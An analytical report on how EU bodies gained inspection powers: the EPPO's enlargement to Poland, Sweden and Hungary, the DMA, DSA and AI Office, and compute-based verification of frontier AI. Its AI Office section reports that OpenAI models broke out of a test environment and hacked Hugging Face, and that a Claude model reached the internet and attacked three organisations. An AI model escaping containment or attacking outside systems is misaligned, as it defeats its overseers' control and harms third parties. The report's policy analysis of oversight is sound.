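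VAT fraud may explain why finance ministries now have reasons to help the EPPO. Unlike EU subsidies, most VAT belongs to the member state. Governments insisted on the €10 million threshold for VAT cases, and the EPPO has since spent much of its effort on money largely owed to those governments. BTA's *EU Expands Powers of European Public Prosecutor's Office* reported that EU finance ministers were also due to give the EPPO access to data on VAT fraud.

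### Poland and Sweden join

Poland's Law and Justice government refused to join the EPPO in 2017 and then refused to cooperate with it as a non-member. In February 2022 Kövesi told the Commission that Poland was not cooperating in 23 EPPO investigations. The government said Polish law did not recognise the EPPO as an authority it could assist.

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023 and asked to join the EPPO within a month. The Commission confirmed Poland's membership on 29 February 2024, the same day it cleared the way for up to €137 billion in EU money that it had withheld over concerns about the independence of Polish courts. By the end of 2025 the EPPO had 92 cases in Poland.

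Sweden's parliament objected to the office in 2013, and its government stayed out in 2017 because it saw little benefit. A Social Democratic government announced in 2019 that Sweden would join, and a centre-right government completed the process in July 2024. Sweden had no frozen money to win back, and it seems simply to have changed its mind about an office that had turned out less intrusive than the one it had objected to.

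### Hungary and the frozen funds

Hungary had far more money at stake under Regulation 2020/2092, the conditionality regulation, which allows the Council to cut a member state's EU funds if breaches of the rule of law harm the EU budget, or seriously risk harming it, in a sufficiently direct way. The Commission proposes the measures, and the Council normally has a month to decide by qualified majority, so a government cannot veto a penalty against itself.

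Hungary and Poland tried to stop the law in November 2020 by blocking the EU's seven-year budget and pandemic recovery fund, which both required unanimous approval. They dropped their veto a month later in return for a promise that the Commission would not use the law until the Court of Justice had ruled on it. The Court upheld it in February 2022. That December the Council used it against Hungary, suspending 55% of three regional funding programmes, or about €6.3 billion. Its reasons included corruption risks in public contracts and conflicts of interest, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026). The EU withheld larger sums under separate rules.

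The regulation could not force Hungary to join the EPPO. It lists poor cooperation with the EPPO as a possible sign of a breach, but only for states that take part. The suspension also did not protect the intended recipients of the money. The regulation requires a government to keep paying them, but CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that the programmes had not yet started, so nobody had a legal claim to payment.

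In response to the pressure, Viktor Orbán's government created an Integrity Authority in 2022 to monitor public contracts and changed the law on the courts in 2023, after which the Commission released about €10 billion. But it did not join the EPPO. According to Telex, it cited sovereignty, the constitutional order and the other countries that had stayed out.

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election of April 2026 after promising to join the EPPO. In late May he handed Hungary's application to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, during a visit that also produced a deal to release €16.4 billion. DW reported that Hungary had until 31 August to pass the reforms it had promised. Joining the EPPO was not formally a condition of the deal. The Commission confirmed Hungary's membership on 10 July. Kurier's *Ungarn tritt offiziell EU-Staatsanwaltschaft bei* (2026) reported the same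 day that finance ministers had cleared the payment of €10 billion from the recovery fund.

The money from the conditionality case came later. On 23 September the Commission found that Hungary had dealt with the problems of 2022, including its ineffective prosecutors, according to Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026). The Council lifted the measures on 13 October and released €4.2 billion. The other €2.1 billion had probably expired, since Hungary loses EU commitments it does not use in time and had already lost about €1 billion this way at the end of 2024.

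The change of government was decisive, as in Poland. The suspension of funds lasted more than three years under Orbán and won other reforms, but it did not change his position on the EPPO. The new government applied to join within weeks of taking office. A government that fears what prosecutors might find will give up a great deal of money to keep them out, and may prefer to offer reforms whose effects it can control.

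The money probably mattered indirectly. Magyar made restoring the funds a priority, so even without a formal condition his government had a strong reason to show the Commission that EU money would be safe in Hungary. The loss of funds may also have helped him win, though voters had other grievances and its effect can't be isolated. His government also had a domestic motive. It asked for the EPPO's competence to reach back to June 2021, so the first cases will mostly concern the Orbán years, and they will be harder to dismiss as revenge because Magyar cannot instruct the prosecutor.

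The EPPO has not yet started work in Hungary. Membership took effect on 2 August 2026, but operations can begin only 20 days after the Council appoints a Hungarian European Prosecutor. The government submitted the necessary bill to parliament on the night of 17 November (Fődi, 2026, *Már a jövő év elején felállhat az Európai Ügyészség Magyarországi Hivatala*). A committee of five will select the candidates for European Prosecutor and ten delegated prosecutors. The prosecutor general proposes two members, judicial bodies two, and the justice minister one. The bill excludes anyone who, in the previous four years, has been a politician or party official or has run a body that handles EU funds.

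The Hungarian office will be a department of the national prosecution service, but the prosecutor general will not be able to instruct it in EPPO cases. Fődi expects it to open in early 2027, while *Jövő nyárig megnyílik az Európai Ügyészség magyar irodája* (Haász, 2026) gives that summer as the latest date. Evidence from 2021 will be up to six years old by then, and the EPPO will depend on what Hungarian authorities have preserved.

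### Denmark and Ireland

Denmark is outside the EPPO because of an exemption from EU justice policy that it negotiated after its voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. The exemption covers the whole field, so a Danish government cannot decide on its own to join the EPPO. In December 2015 the government asked voters to replace the exemption with a right to opt in to individual laws, and 53% voted no.

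Ireland already has such a right but has not used it. The EPPO follows the continental model in which prosecutors direct investigations, while in Ireland the police investigate and an independent Director of Public Prosecutions decides on charges. This difference makes joining harder but not impossible. Telex reports that the justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, expects the legislation for Irish participation to be ready by 2027.

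Now that Hungary has joined the EPPO, every member state without an exemption takes part. The regulation has therefore stopped being a form of enhanced cooperation and become ordinary EU law, as Wahl explains. Any country that joins the EU from now on must accept the EPPO.

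## 2022 to 2026: direct powers over technology companies and AI developers

The founders of the EPPO had to win over governments one at a time. Most governments wanted the Commission to take over enforcement against technology companies, because earlier rules had left the biggest ones to the regulator of one small country.

### Why the cases moved from Dublin to Brussels

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that is Ireland. If an Austrian complained about Facebook, the Austrian regulator had to send the case to the Irish regulator and could object only after the Irish regulator had written a draft decision.

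Other regulators thought the Irish drafts were late and too lenient. In December 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission proposed fining WhatsApp no more than €50 million. The board of national regulators made it reconsider, and in 2021 it fined WhatsApp €225 million. Ireland's draft decision on Meta's data transfers to the United States contained no fine, but in 2023 the board told the Irish regulator to impose one, and it fined Meta €1.2 billion.

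The Irish regulator, which is independent of its government, answered that these were hard cases and that its decisions had to survive appeals. It has since imposed more in fines than any other national data protection authority. It did not obstruct enforcement as Slovenia had obstructed the EPPO, but the pace of enforcement across the EU depended on this one office, and the other national authorities could do little to speed it up.

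In December 2020 the Commission proposed two laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) would impose duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach their customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) would require online platforms to deal with illegal content, and the largest platforms to also deal with the wider risks they create.

The Commission's draft of the DSA still left supervision of even the largest platforms to the country where they were established, and the Commission would step in only if that country failed to act. France wanted the countries where users live to have more say, while Ireland and several other states defended the existing principle. In November 2021 the Council agreed that the Commission should supervise the largest platforms. The principle still applied to all the smaller companies, and Ireland no longer had responsibility for the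 cases that had brought it the most criticism.

The German, French and Dutch governments asked for their own competition authorities to have a bigger role in enforcing the Digital Markets Act (DMA). They secured a right for those authorities to investigate, but only the Commission can find a breach.

Both laws needed only a qualified majority to pass. It probably also helped that the companies were foreign. The seven that the Commission named as gatekeepers in 2023 and 2024 all have parent companies based in the United States or China, so few ministers were giving the Commission power over a leading company from their own country.

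### Inspections under the two laws

The inspection articles follow Regulation 1/2003 closely. Article 23 of the Digital Markets Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*, 2022) gives officials much the same rights at a company's premises as competition inspectors have. Officials can also require the company to give access to its algorithms and IT systems and explain how they work.

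Article 69 of the DSA gives the Commission much the same powers over platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The article also covers the premises of certain other people and firms that may hold relevant information, according to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88) — Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement*. Neither law lets officials search private homes.

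The maximum fine for refusing an inspection is also the same, at 1% of yearly turnover, and national authorities again have to provide any force. For many of these companies, the Commission would need Irish police to force entry, even though it now handles the cases itself.

The Commission's first fines under the two laws concerned conduct that outsiders could see. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for keeping app developers from pointing customers to cheaper offers, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their personal data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the paid blue checkmark deceptive. An official with a phone and an account can establish much of this, but could see very little of an AI developer's safety work that way.

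### What the AI Office can demand from the developer of a model

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other products. Developers must document these models. If a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The rules cover any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

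Only the Commission enforces these rules, through its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, they begin a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The AI Office would normally start by using Article 91 to demand the documents that the developer has to keep and any further information the Office needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

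*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets out how far that access can go. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. It can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company does not learn what the evaluators tested.

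Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to provide documents or access. In urgent cases, it can act on a prima facie finding of a breach and keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, a measure that a developer with many European customers may fear more than a fine.

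None of these powers over models lets officials enter a developer's premises. The July rules mention access to hosting infrastructure, but only as something the developer must provide, and they have no clause on police or judges. A developer that refuses can be fined or lose its European market.

Whether this matters depends on what the AI Office is looking for. Remote access is probably better than a visit for testing a known model, because evaluators can work on the model for weeks from Brussels and the developer's servers may be in another country. But the office has to specify what it wants access to. Since Hoechst, competition inspectors have been able to look for material they could not have identified in advance. The AI Office has no equivalent right over models. If a developer did not disclose a training run or an unfavourable test result, the office would need a whistleblower to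 find out, and it has set up a reporting tool for them.

### Visits to inspect AI systems

The law treats an AI system, such as a chatbot, separately from the model it runs on, and the AI Office can make on-site visits for some systems. The original Act gave the Office general supervisory powers over systems whose developer had also made the model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a European Parliament and Council amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made that supervision exclusive, extended it to AI built into the very large platforms and search engines, and set out the procedure. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

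Under the new Article 75a, officials may enter an operator's business premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff and seal rooms. The clauses on police help and on what a national judge may check are worded almost identically to those in the competition rules. The office can fine an operator up to 3% of turnover for failing to comply with a decision, and can add daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

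The AI Office can inspect remotely and can order a company to retain data and documents, two powers that the Commission's competition department was still seeking in 2026.

National authorities kept oversight of some systems, including those for critical infrastructure, the courts and products that already have their own safety laws. They were not well prepared to oversee the rest. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This may have made governments more willing to let Brussels do the work.

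The AI Office could therefore enter OpenAI's Dublin office to investigate ChatGPT, but not to investigate the model behind it. It is unclear how strictly the courts would separate the two investigations. Article 75a lets officials use what they collect only for "the purpose of this Regulation", which could include a case about the model. However, officials must state the subject of each inspection, and the Deutsche Bahn judgment suggests that the Court would not let them use an inspection of ChatGPT as a pretext for investigating the model. Inspectors in Dublin could also see only what the company keeps there or can access from there, and the people who train the model are mostly in the United States.

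On 12 October the Commission published draft procedural rules for these cases and invited comments until 9 November. The rules cover companies' access to the evidence against them, the protection of business secrets and time limits (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies would get full access to the file only through outside advisers, much as the July rules already provide for models. The Commission planned to adopt the draft before the end of 2026.

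### The first requests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from an OpenAI blog post, but Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Either way, the Commission depended on OpenAI's account of the incident. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

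The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies in the EU. The office asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and then risks a fine.

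On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

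By 6 December enforcement had gone no further. Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). There is no sign yet that the AI Office has used its power to evaluate either company's models, although it could do so without opening proceedings.

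Any case would face a serious legal objection, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the objection succeeded, the AI Office would have little power over a model in the months before release, and perhaps none over a model used only in-house.

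*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. The groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them, for example on the computing power used and on test results. The powers in Article 92 would allow some of these checks, but the groups are asking mainly for people and equipment. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to give the AI Office "adequate resources" but does not name a figure.

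### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems, and governments added national security during the negotiations.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. According to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both civilian and military use must comply with the rules, and so must a military system that someone later uses for, say, policing. The exclusion also refers only to systems, not models, so a developer that sells one model to the public and to an army still owes the AI Office its documents on that model. However, the office cannot examine what the army does with it. A model that a government trained for its own secret use would never reach the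 EU market, so the rules on models would not apply to it.

Euratom inspectors can follow nuclear material until military processing begins, and the accounts show how much leaves civil stocks. A defence ministry, by contrast, can copy a commercial model's weights and train the copy further while the original stays on the developer's servers, and the AI Office's records need not change. The Act also gives the office no procedure for checking a claim that a use is exclusively military, so the office could dispute the claim only without seeing the system.

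### Consumer law

On 11 November 2026 the Commission asked for the same kind of direct power in consumer protection, where it can currently only coordinate national authorities. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), the Commission wants to investigate large EU-wide consumer cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Companies from outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative inside it. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree, but if the proposal rests on the same treaty article as the DMA and the DSA, no single government will be able to block it.

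## Which conditions let a supranational body inspect

The Commission got its powers over the largest technology companies within two years of proposing them, while the first plan for a European prosecutor took twenty years to become law. The table compares ten European inspection powers, oldest first.

| Power | What triggered it | Voting rule | Whom it covers | Who authorises entry | What follows refusal | What reluctant states received | How they could stay out |
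|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel, 1952 | Fear of another war | Treaty, so every signatory | Companies | High Authority | Fine of up to 1% of turnover | Inspectors with no more rights than national tax officials | Not signing |
| Euratom, 1958 | Need for American fuel; mistrust of a nuclear Germany | Treaty, so every signatory | Nuclear plants, including state-owned ones | Commission; President of the Court of Justice if someone resists | Order that the state must carry out | European inspectors in place of American ones; military exemption | Not signing |
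| Competition, 1962 and 2004 | Cartel ban without means of enforcement | Qualified majority | Companies | Commission, plus a national judge for force where national law requires one | Fine (since 2004, up to 1% of turnover), then police | Full share in enforcement for national authorities, from 2004 | No way out |
| OLAF, 1996 and 1999 | Fraud against the EU budget; Santer scandal | Unanimity in 1996, majority in 1999 | Recipients of EU money; EU institutions | OLAF; national authorities if a company resists | No fine; national authorities must help | An office that can only recommend | No way out |
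| State aid visits, current rules from 2015 | Doubts that governments kept to the terms of approved subsidies | Qualified majority | Companies that got the subsidy | Commission, after notice to the government | State must help | Notice; no visits to ministries | No way out |
| Eurostat, 2005 and 2010 | False Greek deficit figures, then a rescue | Qualified majority | Governments | Eurostat, after informing a committee | Public doubt about the figures; infringement case | In-depth visits only where there is a significant risk | No way out |
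| ECB, 2014 | Euro crisis and bank rescues | Unanimity | Banks | ECB, plus a judge as in competition | Fine of up to 10% of turnover, then police | Size threshold; voting safeguards; promise of rescue money | Keeping their own currency |
| EPPO, 2021 | Weak national prosecution of EU fraud | Unanimity, or at least nine willing states | Suspects, including officials | Prosecutor, plus a judge where the law requires one | Police force | College; shared competence; national nominations | Not joining |
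| DMA and DSA, 2022 | Complaints about slow enforcement in Ireland | Qualified majority | Largest technology companies | Commission, plus a judge as in competition | Fine of up to 1% of turnover, then police | National regulators keep smaller companies | No way out |
| AI Office, 2026 | Spread of powerful general-purpose models | Qualified majority | Model developers; operators of some AI systems | No entry for models; for systems, as in competition | Fine of up to 3% of turnover; possible loss of the EU market | Exemption for military and national security systems | No way out |

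Eight features recur often enough to be plausible conditions for inspection:

- other states suffer a visible loss
- reluctant states get something in return
- inspectors mainly visit firms, not governments
- national courts and police supply the force
- a common court has the last word
- objectors can stay out
- the subject is narrow
- refusal has a cost

A feature is not necessary if governments created an inspector without it, and not sufficient if they refused or weakened a power despite it.

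### A shared loss and something in return

Eurostat's history is the best evidence that losses to other states help a supranational body gain investigative powers. Governments gave it much more investigative power after the false Greek figures of 2009, which led to a rescue at their expense, than after those of 2004. The ECB also became a bank supervisor when bank failures threatened taxpayers in other countries.

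But governments have created inspectors without such a loss. The competition rules of 1962 did not follow a sudden crisis, and Euratom guarded against a danger that had not yet occurred. Fraud against the EU budget costs other states money every year, yet governments refused to create a European prosecutor in 2000. A loss seems to persuade ministers mainly when it is sudden and falls on their own budgets.

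Euratom is the clearest example of inspection being exchanged for something else. The United States could withhold each new delivery of nuclear fuel from states that refused inspection. In the 2012 bank deal, governments gave up bank supervision first and expected the money afterwards. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021) note in *Failing forward?* that direct capital injections were no longer an option when Cyprus's banks got into trouble in 2013.

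*Failing outward*, an article about Germany's influence through the European Stability Mechanism, looks at such bargains from the stronger party's side. In its model, a powerful state controls something others need in a crisis and makes access conditional on rules that suit its interests. The American position in the 1950s fits this model quite well, although the United States was never a member of Euratom.

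An exchange is neither necessary nor sufficient. The governments that voted for Eurostat's powers in 2010 got nothing comparable in return. Orbán's government stayed out of the EPPO even after losing billions of euros, though joining was never a formal condition for getting the money back.

### Firms, governments and narrow subjects

Governments have been much readier to let inspectors into company offices than into their own. The best comparison is between competition and state aid, because the same Commission department handles both. It can inspect a suspected cartel member without warning, but it has no right to enter a ministry in a state aid case.

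Some supranational inspections target the state rather than firms. Eurostat can examine government accounts, Euratom inspectors visit state-owned plants, and the Commission inspects national aviation-security authorities. Governments tend to attach tighter terms when they are the target, as they did to Eurostat's in-depth visits.

It is harder to say how much a narrow subject helps. In 2000 governments refused to create a prosecutor for crimes against the EU's finances, but in 2017 most of them accepted one for the same kind of crime. Inspection powers also exist in competition law, which covers almost the whole economy.

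Limits mattered in the bargaining over the EPPO. In *The establishment of the European Public Prosecutor's Office*, Schmeer (2023) analysed official documents and interviewed 29 people, including representatives of 14 member states, and found that some governments feared a "Trojan horse" that would gradually expand its powers. They had some reason to worry, since competition inspectors gained the right to search homes 42 years after their first powers. A narrow remit therefore reassures governments most when widening it requires their fresh consent. Under Article 86, the heads of government must agree unanimously to extend the EPPO to other serious cross-border crime.

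Narrow subjects also leave gaps, such as money laundering, which stayed outside the ECB's tasks.

### National force and a common court

In every case where inspectors can call on force, national authorities supply it, so the cases can't show whether governments would have accepted another arrangement. The closest thing to a test was the Hoechst case, in which the Commission claimed that its officials could search without national help and the Court of Justice disagreed. The governments of 1962 or 2013 probably would not have agreed to let European officials break down doors, but that is a guess, since nobody seems to have proposed it.

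The Court of Justice also has jurisdiction in every case compared here, so the comparison cannot show that governments would have refused inspectors without it. Its effect on how inspectors use their powers is clearer. The ECB kept OLAF's investigators out from 1999 until the Court annulled the ECB's decision in 2003. Without the Court, OLAF would have had to persuade the ECB to let them in.

The Court's power to settle a dispute helps only if the dispute reaches it and it rules in time. National prosecutors decided against the EPPO in Spain in 2022 and in Croatia in 2024, and neither dispute reached the Court. Slovenia's police had finished reading the seized central bank documents long before the judges ruled.

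### A way out for objectors

In six of the ten cases, governments that disliked a power could not stay out of it. A majority could outvote them in all of these cases except the 1996 rules on spot checks, which needed unanimity. Those rules bound every state and left the inspectors heavily dependent on national law. Bank supervision and the EPPO also needed unanimity, but governments could stay out, and the bank supervisor and the EPPO got stronger powers than OLAF. Three cases are thin evidence, but the pattern makes sense, because the most reluctant government sets the limit when every government has a veto and none can stay out.

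Schmeer's interviews show how the option to stay out changed the EPPO negotiations. Opponents had less reason to block the law, because nobody could force them to take part, but they also had less influence over it. A Polish interviewee asked why anyone would make concessions to a country that was not going to join.

France and Germany, by contrast, shaped the text because the office would have made little sense without them. Their justice ministers asked for a college of national prosecutors in March 2013, four months before the Commission published its proposal. Belgium, Italy and Luxembourg preferred a design close to the Commission's. The chambers that now direct cases began as a Commission suggestion to keep the office from becoming too dependent on national governments.

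Staying out also became less attractive once the office was going ahead. A Dutch interviewee said that a state that refuses to take part has no influence and will be "confronted with the EPPO anyway". A Swedish interviewee said it was awkward to be left in a group with governments that Sweden did not usually regard as like-minded. Xinhua's *Hungary approved to join European Public Prosecutor's Office* (2026) reports that Hungary became the 25th member in July 2026.

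The drawback is that states with the most to hide can stay out the longest. Many of Schmeer's interviewees thought the Polish and Hungarian governments used sovereignty as a pretext because their politicians did not want a prosecutor they could not control. Some of these interviewees represented rival governments or EU institutions, so they were hardly neutral, but Hungary did join within months of a change of government, which fits their view.

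### A cost for refusing

Governments created OLAF without letting it fine companies that turn its investigators away, so a penalty for refusal is clearly not a condition for granting investigative powers, though it matters once inspectors arrive and a company can refuse them.

Firms may cooperate with a supervisor more because they need its permission to operate than because it can fine them. Luchtman and Vervaele, in *Summary of main findings and overall conclusions*, compared OLAF with the Commission's competition department, the ECB and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises credit-rating agencies. All except OLAF can fine those who refuse to cooperate. But Luchtman and Vervaele doubt that fines explain why the ECB and ESMA are so well informed, and point out that banks and rating agencies need those bodies' permission to operate. The ECB and ESMA had little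 experience of using their fines at the time, so this argument rests on the design of the rules, not on a measured effect.

Later events in competition law support the idea that inspected parties cooperate more when they depend on the inspector. Companies need no licence from the Commission, and some have broken seals or deleted messages despite the risk of a fine. Governments that will soon need more money from their lenders may likewise fear those lenders more than an infringement case.

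### Granting a power and being able to use it

A shared loss, something in return and a way out influence whether ministers create an inspector. Force, a court and consequences for refusing matter later, when the inspector depends on police officers, judges and regulators who took no part in the bargain.

Luchtman and Vervaele describe the national support that EU inspectors need. In competition and banking, EU law ensures that each country has a counterpart authority that shares information, has its own investigative powers and can get help from the police. OLAF had no such partner in most countries. Of the six countries they studied, only the Netherlands had passed specific legislation for working with OLAF, and even there, cooperation over EU spending remained difficult. In Germany and the Netherlands, an on-the-spot check had to stop as soon as it produced a suspicion, and the case then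 went to the judicial authorities.

Concessions that win votes can also make a power harder to use. According to *The Establishment of the European Public Prosecutor's Office*, an article by Commission officials, most governments considered the college necessary for their political support of the EPPO. The most controversial topics were the office's competence and whether a prosecutor from the country where a case arose should supervise it. The final text gave national authorities a say on both. The office's later disputes in Slovenia and Croatia arose where the law left decisions to national authorities.

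An inspector may also hold back if it needs the votes of the governments it inspects for its other work. Kelemen and Pavone (2022) argue that the Commission became reluctant to bring infringement cases against member states, although its legal powers had not shrunk, because its leaders worried about losing governments' support for new laws. This is less of a problem for the ECB, which does not need ministers' votes to run monetary policy.

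### Why governments agree at all

Credible commitment theory is one of several explanations scholars have offered for why states hand over enforcement. Every government gains if all of them enforce a common rule, but each is tempted to go easy on its own firms, so they don't trust one another to enforce it. An outside enforcer lets them hold one another, and themselves, to the rule.

This explains Merkel's wish for an independent supervisor of Spanish banks. It also fits Magyar's government, which needed to convince others that EU money would be safe in Hungary. But the theory suggests that governments should create the strongest inspectors where they are most tempted to cheat, and they have done nearly the opposite. Inspectors have some of the weakest rights over subsidies and deficit figures, where governments are surely tempted. Visits may matter less for state aid, because governments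 must already notify subsidies and recover illegal ones, but there was no such substitute for deficit figures.

The theory also does not easily explain why the powers over platforms and AI models went to the Commission, which politicians lead, rather than to an independent agency. Bruegel has examined whether such an agency should take them over, because the Commission might enforce too much or too little.

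Tallberg gives more credit to the EU's own institutions, arguing in *European Governance and Supranational Institutions* that the Commission and the Court of Justice played an independent part in building an enforcement system that is exceptionally effective for an international organisation. The Commission renewed its Eurostat request in 2010 and kept its EPPO proposal despite national parliaments' objections. The Court held in the Panasonic case that surprise inspections were lawful.

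Pressure of this kind helps to explain why a proposal is ready when governments want one. It does less to explain when they accept one, because the Commission asked unsuccessfully for a prosecutor in 2000 and for Eurostat's powers in 2005. Governments have sometimes gone further than the Commission asked, as they did over the largest platforms in the DSA.

Jones and colleagues explain the timing through repeated crises, a pattern they call "failing forward". Governments with different aims settle on the least that all of them can accept. The resulting institution has gaps, which contribute to a later crisis, and governments then respond with another partial repair. They expect this mainly when three things are true:

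- the crisis affects many states, is unfamiliar and seems to threaten the survival of existing arrangements
- the EU already has some authority in the field, but not all of it
- going back to national solutions would be very expensive

Eurostat fits the "failing forward" pattern well. The Commission had identified the gap before the crisis and ministers had declined to close it, so this is more than a case of finding a gap to blame afterward, which is possible with almost any institution. Bank supervision fits too, since the euro would have been very costly to undo. The EPPO and the platform laws fit poorly, because no comparable crisis preceded them. Jones and colleagues present failing forward as one pattern among several, and they discuss research on how the EU "failed to fail forward" when Hungary and Poland attacked the rule of law.

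These explanations mostly leave out national regulators, who may lose authority to a European inspector. In 2011 the EU assigned its energy regulators' agency, ACER, to monitor wholesale energy trading across the EU for manipulation. National energy regulators supported this, and few of them did such monitoring themselves.

Securities regulators faced the same kind of cross-border manipulation and discussed giving ESMA a role similar to ACER's. By then the British regulator had built an expensive surveillance system, and the French and German regulators followed. The idea never got past informal talks. ACER's task was to monitor trading data and did not include entering premises, but the contrast with ESMA suggests that a supranational inspector is easier to create before national ones exist. A severe crisis can overcome this obstacle. National bank supervisors were well established in 2012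 and still lost supervision of the largest banks to the ECB.

### How much ten cases can prove

Ten cases are too few to test eight conditions, especially when two of the conditions never vary. Counting how many cases fit each condition would suggest false precision. Pairs of cases that are alike in most respects give more useful evidence, such as Eurostat in 2005 and 2010, competition and state aid, or energy and securities trading, though even these pairs differ in more than one respect.

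The cases are also not independent, because lawmakers copied earlier rules, such as the fine of 1% of turnover and the Hoechst limits on national judges. Luchtman and Vervaele found that competition law had been the model for other inspectors. The platform laws and the AI Office therefore add little evidence that governments would accept such powers without a precedent, but they do show that governments may accept an inspection model more easily once they have accepted it in another field.

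Selection bias is also a problem, because most of the cases are successes. Refusals leave less of a record, and fields where nobody proposed an inspector leave almost none. The talks about ESMA, for instance, never produced a formal proposal that governments could reject. The true rate of refusal is probably higher than the table shows.

The strongest objection is that all the cases are European. Most of these governments already shared a market, a budget and a court when they accepted a new inspector, and they would have lost a lot by leaving the EU. The coal and steel inspectors are a partial exception, because the six founders created the court and the inspectors in the same treaty. But they did so within six years of the end of the Second World War, while West Germany was still under Allied occupation and had much to gain from being treated as an equal.

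Evidence from outside Europe shows that some kinds of inspection do not require a common court with the last word. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected civil nuclear plants for decades in countries that share no such court. However, no inspector without one has gained powers over private companies as broad as the Commission's.

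## What the European cases mean for international verification of frontier AI

No government has agreed to let foreign inspectors examine its AI companies, but researchers have worked out in some detail what such inspectors would need to check. Most methods that work today require someone to enter a building, so Europe's experience with reluctant member states is relevant even though no other region has comparable institutions.

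### What inspectors would need to check

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in large data centres. The chips are expensive and few companies can make them, so most proposals would verify an agreement by tracking computing power, or compute.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the work that a developer declares from the work it does not. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that the developer produced its models as it described and that its safety test results are genuine. They must also account for all other use of known data centres and look for data centres that nobody has declared. The proposals cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves universities and small companies alone. They rely on six sources of evidence, or "layers":

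- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use
- programmes that encourage and protect whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- other states' intelligence services

In its full form, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so the system would still work if one failed. The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, though nobody knows how effective they would be. The technical layers still need much research, and Baker and colleagues think states probably could not rely on them until that research is done.

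Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a bilateral deal. They start with finding the chips, which inspectors could do immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Later, chips could report their own location, and servers around the world would check it by timing the chips' replies.

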